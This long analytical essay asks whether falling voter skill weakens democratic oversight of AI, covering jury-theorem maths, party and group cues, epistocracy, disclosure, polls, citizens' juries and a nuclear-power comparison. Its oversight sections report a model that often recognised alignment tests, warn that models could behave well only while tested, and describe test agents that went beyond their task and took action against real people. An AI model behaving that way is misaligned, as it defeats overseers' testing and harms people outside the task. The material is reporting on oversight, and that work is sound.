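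| Each voter's chance of being right | 1,001 independent voters | Large electorate, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 0.52 | 90% | 57% |
| 0.48 | 10% | 43% |

Even a correlation as small as 0.05 between votes means that the share of voters who get a question right varies enough to make the majority wrong on about a third of questions. The share averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, because some questions come with helpful news coverage and others with misleading coverage. When the share drops below half, the majority is wrong however many people vote.

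In the table, shared errors lower the majority's accuracy by 33 percentage points, and the fall in individual accuracy from 0.55 to 0.52 lowers it by about 10. That fall would make no difference among millions of independent voters, but when errors are correlated, each percentage point of lost individual accuracy lowers the majority's accuracy by more than three.

A rough calculation can compare the effect of falling test scores with that of rising correlation. Suppose that 10% of voters can work out that the bill is the better choice and the rest guess evenly, so that the average chance of being right is 0.55. Suppose also that reading skill drops by 28 PISA points, as it did among OECD pupils between 2015 and 2025, and that working out the answer depends on reading as steeply as in the illustrative PISA formula. The 10% then shrinks to about 7%, and the average chance falls to 0.536. With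 a correlation of 0.05, the majority would be right about 63% of the time instead of 67%. Doubling the correlation to 0.10 while skill stayed the same would reduce the majority's accuracy by almost the same amount. The decline in reading would also take decades to spread through the electorate, whereas a false story can reach most voters in a week.

### Where the correlation comes from

The economist Serguei Kaniovski showed that electorates with the same average skill and the same correlation between pairs of voters can have quite different chances of a correct majority, as Braha and de Aguiar (2026) explain in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. The difference depends on which contacts the voters share.

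The worst case is when everybody relies on the same source. Suppose each voter copies the same commentator 22% of the time and otherwise judges alone, and both the commentator and the voters are right 55% of the time. The correlation between two voters is then 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.05, the same as before. (Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to convert between an opinion leader's influence and a correlation in this way.) About 65% of voters are right when the commentator is right, but only 43% are when the commentator is wrong. The majority is therefore right exactly when the commentator is, which is 55% of the time rather than the 67% that the approximation gives.

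Influence among friends is much less harmful. If each of a million voters had a correlation of 0.05 with a hundred acquaintances and none with anyone else, the electorate would still be equivalent to about 167,000 independent voters. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that large electorates can still find the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their errors move together, becomes small as the population grows.

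Braha and de Aguiar model what happens when voters start with no information and talk to each other for a long time. Each voter repeatedly meets a random person and adopts that person's view, while a few leaders never change their minds. If three of five leaders are right and voters listen only to the leaders, each voter is independently right 60% of the time, and the majority of a large electorate is almost always right. When voters also copy each other, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 69% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, majorities did worse on networks with a few very well-connected people, whom others copy disproportionately often, and better where people mostly talked to their neighbours.

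The people in this model don't give reasons, so we can learn little from it about real argument, in which a person can point out the flaw in the accident figures and persuade others. But it shows that discussion doesn't automatically add information, because people who pass on what they heard can make a few sources count many times over.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the Condorcet jury theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. In this version, voters do better than chance on most questions but worse than chance on some, where the evidence they share is misleading. A larger electorate is still more reliable than a smaller one, but however large it grows, it is right only about as often as the shared evidence points to the right answer. This suggests that better sources would help a public more than better reading skills would, at least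 once the average reader can follow those sources. An AI model that millions of people consult could become such a source. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, found a correlation of 0.96 between votes, so three votes carried about as much information as one.

### Voting by cues

People rely on shared sources because no one can study every issue, and some political scientists think this is quite safe. A cue is a simple signal, such as an endorsement, that lets a person judge an issue without studying it.

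*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) provides the classic evidence, from California's 1988 vote on five competing car insurance propositions. Campaigners spent more than $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry, including some that went through organisations that looked like consumer groups. Neither major party had backed any of the five. Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and sorted them by how much they knew about the propositions and whether they knew the insurers' position. Badly informed voters who knew that position voted much like well-informed ones.

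The blogger jbroad reanalysed Lupia's data in 2019 and found a flaw in the measure of knowledge. Voters who left an answer blank got credit for knowing what a proposition would not do, so in a simulation more than half of random guessers counted as well informed. With a stricter score, the pattern was weaker but still present. Poorly informed voters who knew the insurers' position now differed from the best-informed group by 3 to 8 percentage points on each proposition, compared with at most 2.5 under Lupia's scoring. Poorly informed voters who didn't know the insurers' position differed by 11 to 36 points.

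Lupia did not control who learned the insurers' position, so his survey cannot show that the cue caused the similar votes. People who knew it may have been more interested in insurance, or have talked to better-informed friends. Voting like informed voters also doesn't prove that people voted well, because the informed voters may themselves have been wrong.

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later worked out when cues help. According to *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), Lupia's lecture slides on their book, a listener follows a speaker's advice only if the speaker seems knowledgeable and seems to share the listener's interests. The advice improves the decision only if both impressions are correct. Outside forces, such as penalties for lying or a chance that someone will check the claim, can substitute for trust in the speaker. In their laboratory experiments, people won money by correctly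 predicting coin tosses with an adviser's help. The researchers sometimes paid the adviser for correct predictions and sometimes for wrong ones.

Real voters often get the speaker's interests wrong. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, asked 3,178 Americans to place large interest groups on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% said they did not know, and people were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. Both liberals and conservatives tended to think the groups shared their own ideology. The researchers then showed people how real groups had rated their representatives in Congress. The ratings did not give people a more accurate idea of how their representatives had voted, but a good rating made them more likely to support the representative, even when they disagreed with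 the group that gave it.

These were survey experiments, so they show that ratings caused changes in people's answers. A real campaign might correct the mistake, since opponents have every reason to expose a misleading endorsement. Still, the finding is a problem for the argument that cues make knowledge unnecessary, because voters have to know something about a group to interpret its cue. If a hypothetical Alliance for Safe Innovation, funded by AI developers, opposed the accident-reporting bill, many voters who want strict rules would probably assume the group was on their side.

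Party labels are more familiar and usually work, but they can mislead too. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* compared what Americans believed about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes with how the senators had voted. Politically interested people were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party, but also the most likely to be wrong when a senator broke with it, because they relied on the party label in both cases.

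### Is the public wiser than its members?

Polls have long shown that many individuals know little about policy. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied what percentages of the public supported and opposed various policies, using questions that pollsters had repeated over the years, and found that these collective preferences are quite stable. They argue that the random part of individual answers cancels out when enough people answer, and what remains reflects real and reasonable views. *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (2012) similarly finds more rationality in American politics as a whole than the average citizen's limited awareness would suggest.

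As in Condorcet's theorem, individual errors cancel out only if they don't mostly lean the same way. If 70% of people answer at random, their answers split evenly and the other 30% decide the result. But if a shared false belief makes the 70% lean one way, the result leans with them and can stay there for decades, so a stable opinion may still be wrong.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish governments for things no government controls, such as droughts, and judge the economy mostly by the last few months before an election. This challenges the idea that even voters who know nothing about policy can judge results and throw out a government that performs badly. History News Network's *Review of “Democracy for Realists” by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels* calls this critique perhaps the strongest part of the book. Achen and Bartels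 think most people vote out of loyalty to a social group or party.

The accident-reporting law shows how judging by results can go wrong. Recorded accidents rose in the neighbouring state after the law passed, so voters there who judged by results would punish the legislators who had made the accidents visible.

*The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior* argues that Achen and Bartels give the public too little credit. On this view, group politics has content because it depends on people recognising a shared grievance that politics could address. Workers who lose their jobs to software, for example, can know what they want from a government without understanding machine learning, though they may need to understand it to judge whether a given bill would deliver what they want.

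*Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* (2023) argues that the debate over cues has been hard to settle because researchers disagree about what voters ought to be doing. Lupia considers voters competent if they would make the same choice with more information, but a critic who wants voters to understand the consequences of a policy will find the same people incompetent.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

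If voters decide badly because they know too little, one remedy is to give better-informed people more power, which philosophers call epistocracy. Its best-known current advocate, Jason Brennan, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He discusses options such as restricting the vote to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or giving extra votes to those who know more.

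Mathematics offers some support for giving better reasoners more votes. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes equally skilled voters, and when skill varies, adding weaker voters can make a group's decisions less accurate. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that an arbitrary set of voters will almost surely fail to meet the theorem's conditions. In its model, giving everyone at least one vote, and more to people who reason well, makes a correct group decision nearly certain. But the extra votes must go to people who do reason well, and somebody has to decide who they are. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can identify the more competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so those without a vote could rightly refuse to be ruled by the others.

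In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore distinguishes arguments that majority rule is fair from arguments that it produces good decisions, and develops the second kind. A larger and more varied group brings more ways of looking at a problem, and people who think differently tend to make different mistakes, which cancel out. She sees voting as a complement to open discussion. People first talk to find good options, then vote to predict which will work best.

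In terms of the jury theorem, Landemore claims that including everyone lowers the correlation enough to make up for lower average skill. Suppose each member of the public has a 0.55 chance of being right, with a correlation of 0.05. Each member of a knowledgeable minority has a 0.58 chance, but they went to the same universities and read the same newspapers, so their correlation is 0.15. The public's majority is then right 67% of the time and the minority's 66%. If each member of the minority had a 0.60 chance, its majority would be right 70% of the time, more often than the public's.

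So the dispute depends partly on numbers that researchers would have to measure issue by issue. Most people with new AI doctorates go to work in the industry, which makes the people who know most about AI unusually alike in that respect. Brennan's argument is stronger on questions where experts have no shared stake in the answer.

Brennan's aim may be partly met without a test, because badly informed people can choose not to vote. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, everyone wants the right outcome, people who know little abstain so as not to outvote those who know more, and the resulting turnout is the best possible. This works only if people know how little they know. The Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot wrongly thought they had learned as much as the others, which suggests that people sometimes overestimate what they know.

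### What skill does for political judgement

All of these models assume that more skilled people are more likely to be right about politics. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave people a table of results that is easy to misread. Such a table might show that 200 of the 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, against 80 of the 100 who did not. The cream looks good if one compares 200 with 80, but 67% got better with it and 80% without it. When the results were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were much better at reading the table. Others saw the same numbers presented as the results of a gun-control measure. Their answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their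 skill with numbers selectively, to defend what their side believes.

If that were generally true, better mathematics teaching would make voters disagree more about politically charged evidence, and falling numeracy would do less harm than it seems. But the result has not held up well. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found that people overall were biased towards their own side, but not that numerate people were more biased. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four other studies that did not find the effect, and a fifth, from 2023, that tried to address criticisms of the earlier ones and did not find it either. In an email that the statistician Gelman published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), Kahan objected to a claim of failed replication, writing that the study behind it had a different sample size and less suitable variation in numeracy and ideology.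 That is a fair objection to one small study, but it gets weaker as null results add up.

Only part of the original finding was causal. The researchers randomly assigned people to see skin cream or guns, so the topic did change the answers. They could not assign numeracy, and numerate people also differ from others in education and interest in politics, which could explain some of the difference in their answers. The safest finding seems to be that people who are good with numbers read a table better when they have no stake in the answer. Numeracy should also help people compare accident rates before and after a reporting law, as long as AI does not divide people the way guns do in America.

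Reflective thinking, the habit of checking one's first answer, has a clearer link with judging the news. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked Americans to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines. People who did well on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were better at telling the two apart, including when a false headline favoured their own side. This is a correlation, but Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) later ran an experiment to test whether reflection was the cause. Participants first judged headlines in a hurry while holding a pattern in memory, then judged them again with time to think. With more time, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones.

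The experiment changed people's effort but not their ability, so it supports the idea that inattention is part of the problem. It does not show whether a lasting decline in reflective habits has made electorates more gullible, and judging headlines in an online survey is very different from choosing a policy.

Childhood ability also predicts whether people vote. Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) used a study that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were more likely to vote in the 2001 general election, when they were about 30, and more likely to sign petitions and go to demonstrations. Voting cannot have caused scores recorded twenty years earlier, but family background could have influenced both, and ability may work mainly by keeping people in education. Turnout also doesn't measure how well people judge. If the link is causal,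 falling ability would reduce turnout, mostly among people who find politics hardest to follow. That might raise the average skill of those who still vote, while leaving the others unrepresented.

### When a fall in skill would do most harm

A small loss of skill can change a result when people's errors lean the same way. In the earlier example, 10% of voters can work out that the AI bill is the better choice. Suppose the others, instead of guessing evenly, split 45 to 55 against it because they have all seen the headline that accidents rose by half. The bill passes with 50.5%. If reading skill falls and the 10% becomes 7%, support drops to 49% and the bill fails. In an electorate of millions with no other source of error, a loss of skill that would be hard to notice in daily life has taken the public from almost always right to almost always wrong on questions like this one.

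A trusted endorsement would do more for these voters than restoring their reading skill. If one in ten of those who can't work out the answer followed the endorsement of someone who can and who shares their interests, support would go back up to 54%. Where nobody trusts such a person, or a developer's front group looks just as trustworthy, voters must rely on their own reading of the evidence, so their skill matters a great deal.

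New issues tend to lack good cues. The Californians of 1988 had dealt with insurance companies all their lives and could guess what an insurer wanted from a ballot proposition. On whether companies should report accidents with very large AI models, parties may not have settled positions, and few people know which groups represent whom. General political knowledge shows little sign of decline, but it is not much help on such a question. As an issue ages, people learn what positions parties and groups take and need less skill to vote sensibly on it. Weak skills would therefore do the most damage to early decisions, which can be hard to undo if companies and customers have adapted to them.

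## How a public oversees AI, step by step

A decline in voters' skill weakens democratic control of AI only if some step between a company's conduct and the government's response depends on that skill. Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing breaks into a stranger's computer. Before the public can act, the break-in has to become known, and a journalist or researcher has to notice it and explain why it matters. Enough people have to care, and their demands have to reach officials, who have to be able to judge the problem and then make a rule. Somebody has to enforce that rule and revise it as the technology changes. If any step fails completely, success at the others makes little difference.

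| Step | What it draws on | Mostly from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Facts become public | Inside knowledge, willingness to disclose | Developers, their employees, outside testers |
| Someone notices and explains | Reasoning, specialist skill, time | Journalists, researchers, campaign groups |
| Enough people care | Attention, a little knowledge | The public |
| The demand reaches officials | Knowledge of procedure, effort | Voters, parties, organised groups |
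| Officials judge and act | Specialist knowledge and skill | Legislators, their staff, regulators |
| Someone enforces and revises the rule | Specialist skill, steady attention | Regulators, courts, people who complain |

Oversight depends mainly on ordinary citizens at only two steps, caring about a problem and passing on the demand for action. The other steps depend on a few thousand specialists, whose skill can be very different from the average person's.

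### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot watch everything themselves. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress checks on government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it creates rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and complain about them, and it steps in when they complain.

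The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, gives yearly budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm comes from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for medical care. Congress investigated and passed a law.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms can be sensible and isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. The people a decision affects have the most reason to watch it, and their watching takes none of Congress's time or money. Alarms also require little of the average voter, because one well-informed veterans' group can spot problems on behalf of millions of people.

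But an alarm works only if someone suffers harm, knows it, can tell what caused it and complains while there is still time to act. Many problems with AI products meet those conditions. For example, a customer who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can go to a newspaper. But a job applicant rejected by a program usually cannot tell that software made the decision. If a hospital's doctors slowly get worse at spotting growths without AI, there may be no single patient who could complain. And if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, or escaped its developer's control, there might be no alarm before the disaster. Only patrols can catch risks like these in time, and patrols need inspectors with access to the models.

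### What becomes public

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders want to keep future models in-house, and others want companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage.

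The public learned about the debate because employees talked to a reporter. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, insiders pulled the fire alarm. Nobody outside the companies could have done so, however well they read or reason. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many employees disagree.

Some disclosure comes from the developers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will investigate and publish cases of unintended model behavior, along with six reports from the previous six months. The reports are useful, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI itself decides what counts as a case.

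Legislators can require developers to report more. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The hypothetical AI bill from earlier sections would do something similar. But the California office publishes only anonymised totals, so officials will learn more from the law than voters will.

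Outside testing is the closest thing AI oversight has to a patrol, and it is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by the Institute's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

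A restaurant that recognises the health inspector can keep its kitchen clean just for that day, and a model that recognises a test could likewise behave well only during tests. The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved any differently when it considered that it might be in a test. But good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests than they would be if it had no idea it was being tested. This problem does not depend on how well the public reads.

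### Noticing and explaining

OpenAI's six reports are on its website, but few people will read them, and fewer can tell a harmless oddity from a warning sign. This step takes a lot of skill, but only a few people need it, since one reporter can explain a problem to millions.

Falling school scores have hardly affected working journalists and researchers yet, because most of them left school before reading scores began to drop. Among today's 15-year-olds, the strongest readers' scores have also fallen somewhat less than the average. The supply of paid explainers is a more immediate problem. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, according to Northwestern University's journalism school. The AI industry also employs many of the people best able to explain AI, and it often restricts what they can say.

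### Concern without much knowledge

Americans are worried about AI, and they agree about it more than about most political questions. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

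The opinion that AI is advancing too quickly seems firm, though people sometimes give pollsters opinions they don't really hold. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a February survey of 5,119 adults that asked nearly the same question and let people answer "not sure". Sixteen per cent did, yet 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Those who were unsure seem to be people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow, though the two surveys were seven months apart and used different samples.

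Opinions about who should act are less settled. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the president rather than the regulators. Asked which party they trust more on AI, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job (Labow). This leaves voters without a clear party cue to follow on AI.

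Public knowledge of the technology is limited. The pollster YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans could say what "LLM" (large language model) stands for. Only 41% of people who use AI every day could. In a survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that the survey covered 2,301 adults in August 2025.

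The mistake about databases could matter, because someone who makes it would misjudge which rules are feasible. If a chatbot looked up its answers in a database, its maker could fix any bad answer by correcting an entry, and a company that could not guarantee safe behaviour would simply be careless. But the mistake does not seem to stop people from wanting human control, and it cannot be a sign of decline, because hardly anyone had used such a tool before late 2022. The age pattern in YouGov's survey is also evidence against decline, since 60% of Gen Z knew what LLM stands for, compared with 18% of baby boomers. That gap probably reflects familiarity with the products more than deeper understanding.

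So the public tells officials what it wants from AI, but not how to achieve it. Most people want AI to develop more slowly and stay under human control, but few could say whether a given bill would achieve either. This division of labour is normal in a democracy, and it works when someone trustworthy turns the public's wishes into a proposal.

### From opinion to office

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided directly on 41 local measures on the data centres that power AI, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Ortutay and Sanders had reported in October that data centres were also prominent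 in major races.

Voters did not need to understand machine learning to vote on a data centre. They could see the site, read their electricity bills and find the question on a ballot paper, and local government had the power to refuse. None of these conditions holds for the decision to train a stronger model. If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in another county and train the same models. Still, the votes are good evidence that people have not become too distracted to act on a technical subject.

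The signal was weaker in national politics. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67% of adults disapproved of the president's handling of AI, but that disapproval matters less if voters care more about other issues.

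Between elections, governments can ask people what they think. *Lost in Translation* examines three such consultations. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI roadmap. The United States received 326 on AI models that anyone can download, or about one for every million Americans.

The low numbers are due more to how the consultations were run than to the public. The American agency posted nine main questions with 52 sub-questions in an official journal. Colombia left its form open for just over a week and did not attach the draft it wanted people to discuss. More than half of the Colombian replies came from academics. Most people never heard of either consultation, and someone with a job and a family would have struggled to answer one.

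Officials also made little visible use of the answers. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant contributions, but the document doesn't identify them. The American agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Australia did better, holding an online town hall with 345 people, publishing an account of what it had heard and setting up a temporary expert group in response. *Lost in Translation* still rates none of the three governments as responsive, which seems harsh on Australia, though the expert group lasted only until September 2024. Across rich countries, 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation, and such low expectations are reasonable given this record.

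### Giving citizens time to think

Consultations attract people who already have a view. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls instead recruit a cross-section of the public, give them information and let them question experts before they decide.

In 2019, researchers in Britain ran two citizens' juries on AI, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 members each. Over five days the jurors heard from specialists and discussed whether accuracy or explainability matters more when an AI system cannot fully provide both. They considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation scheme. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In the other two they valued explanation at least as much,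 because a rejected applicant can learn from the reasons and a reviewer can use them to spot bias.

The jurors used the facts of each case to decide how much explanations mattered, whereas experts had tended to assume that patients would want explanations above all. Thirty-six people are too few to represent Britain, and organisers who choose the witnesses can shape the outcome. The published votes also show the jurors' final views more clearly than how much those views had changed.

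Officials did act in this case. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had worked with the organisers while preparing advice for companies. Its guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute, makes "consider context" one of its main principles. Much of the jury's influence probably came from answering a narrow question that the regulator was about to decide anyway.

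In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger exercise, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed online how chatbots should behave. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after. By the end, majorities accepted that a chatbot could sound human and use past conversations, provided that users knew. The exercise was weak oversight because Meta chose the topic and could ignore the result, though it may well have helped the company design a better chatbot.

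The better evidence on whether deliberation changes minds comes from topics other than AI. In 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects in a project called America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart, while the views of a comparison group that did not take part changed much less.

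These experiments fit the distinction between typical and maximal performance. A person who skims headlines about AI in an ordinary week can weigh a hard trade-off when given five days, good information and a reason to try. Governments can provide these without waiting for test scores to recover, but only for small groups at a time.

### Officials who can judge

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the Institute as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. A UK government factsheet says that the Institute tests leading systems before and after release, and that developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. This testing is a police patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. Britain has no dedicated AI law, though, so the Institute can find a problem but cannot forbid a release.

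Even a skilled team can lose control of a test. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident the Institute had reported in August. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring while tests run. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing. The Institute deserves credit for publishing the incident, but some of its testing was on hold for weeks while companies kept developing models.

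Legislatures have less expertise. The US Congress had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Officials who lack in-house experts turn to outsiders. *Lost in Translation* notes that governments tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI, and who often have a direct interest in how the government regulates it.

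Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, draws a much bleaker conclusion in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that existing law cannot hold advanced AI to account at all, in democracies or dictatorships. Software that acts on its own is not a legal person, so courts cannot find that it intended anything, and it does not fear punishment. Veitch also quotes Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who describes law enforcement as fragmented among "numerous small and under-resourced actors", while large companies move easily across borders.

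Nemitz's point about resources is stronger than Veitch's argument. Like an AI model, a reactor is not a legal person, and governments regulate reactors by licensing their owners. Companies own today's most capable models, so a court has someone to fine. Veitch's argument would matter more if AI agents came to run and pay for themselves without an owner. Until then, the main obstacle is a shortage of staff with the right skills and powers, which a government can fix by funding more of them. It would need hundreds of specialists, and even a country with falling test scores can find that many.

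### A law and its record

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, long enough for researchers and auditors to see how it works. If an employer uses certain software to screen job candidates, an independent auditor must check the software for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not all have broken the law, because the law covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules.

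In a 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Almost nobody complained, most likely because candidates who never learn about the software have nothing to complain about. The department's reviewers missed most of what they were looking for, though the auditors saw it. A published register of every employer's software and inspectors with the auditors' skills would have helped far more than better-read job applicants.

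Governments also have trouble revising rules in time. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems, including the human-oversight clause, were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them by at least a year. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, and means voters who wanted those protections will have to stay interested for longer.

### The example of nuclear power

In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted against, and the plant has never run. In 1989, voters in Sacramento, California, closed a working reactor. Few of these voters could have explained how a reactor controls a chain reaction, which suggests that a public can control a technology without much technical knowledge.

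It is less clear that the public controlled nuclear power wisely. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which two groups of laypeople, members of the League of Women Voters and college students, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that Germany's decision to close reactors caused over 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because the country burned more coal and gas instead. High construction costs also deterred American utilities, so public opposition deserves only part of the credit or blame.

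Some features of nuclear power helped an inexpert public oversee it. A reactor is large and stays in one place, and in most countries its owner needs a licence before switching it on. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work full-time at every operating plant, so American voters did not have to rely on alarms alone. Escaped radiation can also alert people to an accident. In April 1986, instruments at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident.

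An AI model has almost none of these features. A company can use a powerful model internally without a licence, copy it in minutes and change it from month to month. No instrument in a neighbouring country would detect that the model had begun to deceive its testers. Austria could at least keep reactors off its own soil, but if a country refuses to build a model, one built elsewhere can still reach its citizens. Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like a power station, which may be why local voters have had much more success with them than with models.

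### Where the chain is weakest

Public concern is now one of the stronger steps in overseeing AI, while disclosure and enforcement are the weakest. Voters mostly learn what the most powerful models can do from companies or employees who choose to disclose it, and models may recognise when they are being tested. Where a rule exists, as in New York, there may be no proper check on whether employers follow it. The next weakest step is getting public opinion to influence those in office. Voters can decide on a data centre when it is on the ballot, but they have no comparable way to influence the development of models themselves.

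Poor public skill explains very little of this. If it were the main cause, countries whose adults read better would probably have stricter rules. Japan has the smallest share of low-skilled adults in the OECD, yet its 2025 AI law contains no penalties. South Korea, where adult literacy has fallen steeply, has had an AI law in force since January 2026 that provides for fines, though the government promised a grace period before imposing them. Two countries are too few to prove the point, and passing a law does not guarantee oversight, but the comparison suggests that industrial policy and political institutions matter more than test scores at this stage.

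The public's skill at interpreting information could matter more later, if AI companies disclose more. As long as they publish little, careful readers of AI news have hardly more to go on than careless ones. If laws forced developers to publish every serious incident, voters would have to interpret the figures correctly, as in the example of the invented AI bill, or know whom to trust.

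## AI as adviser and persuader of the public

If laws forced AI developers to publish every serious incident, few voters would read the reports, but many might ask a chatbot what they meant. How well those voters judged AI policy would then depend on the chatbot as well as their own skill. A chatbot can explain a technical document, check a claim or summarise a debate for someone who would struggle to do it alone. It can also pass on mistakes, or argue for whatever its operator wants. In experiments, chatbots seem to help and harm people largely through the same ability to produce many relevant claims very quickly.

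### Changing minds with evidence

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Many researchers had assumed that people hold such beliefs for reasons other than evidence, and that a short conversation therefore could not weaken them.

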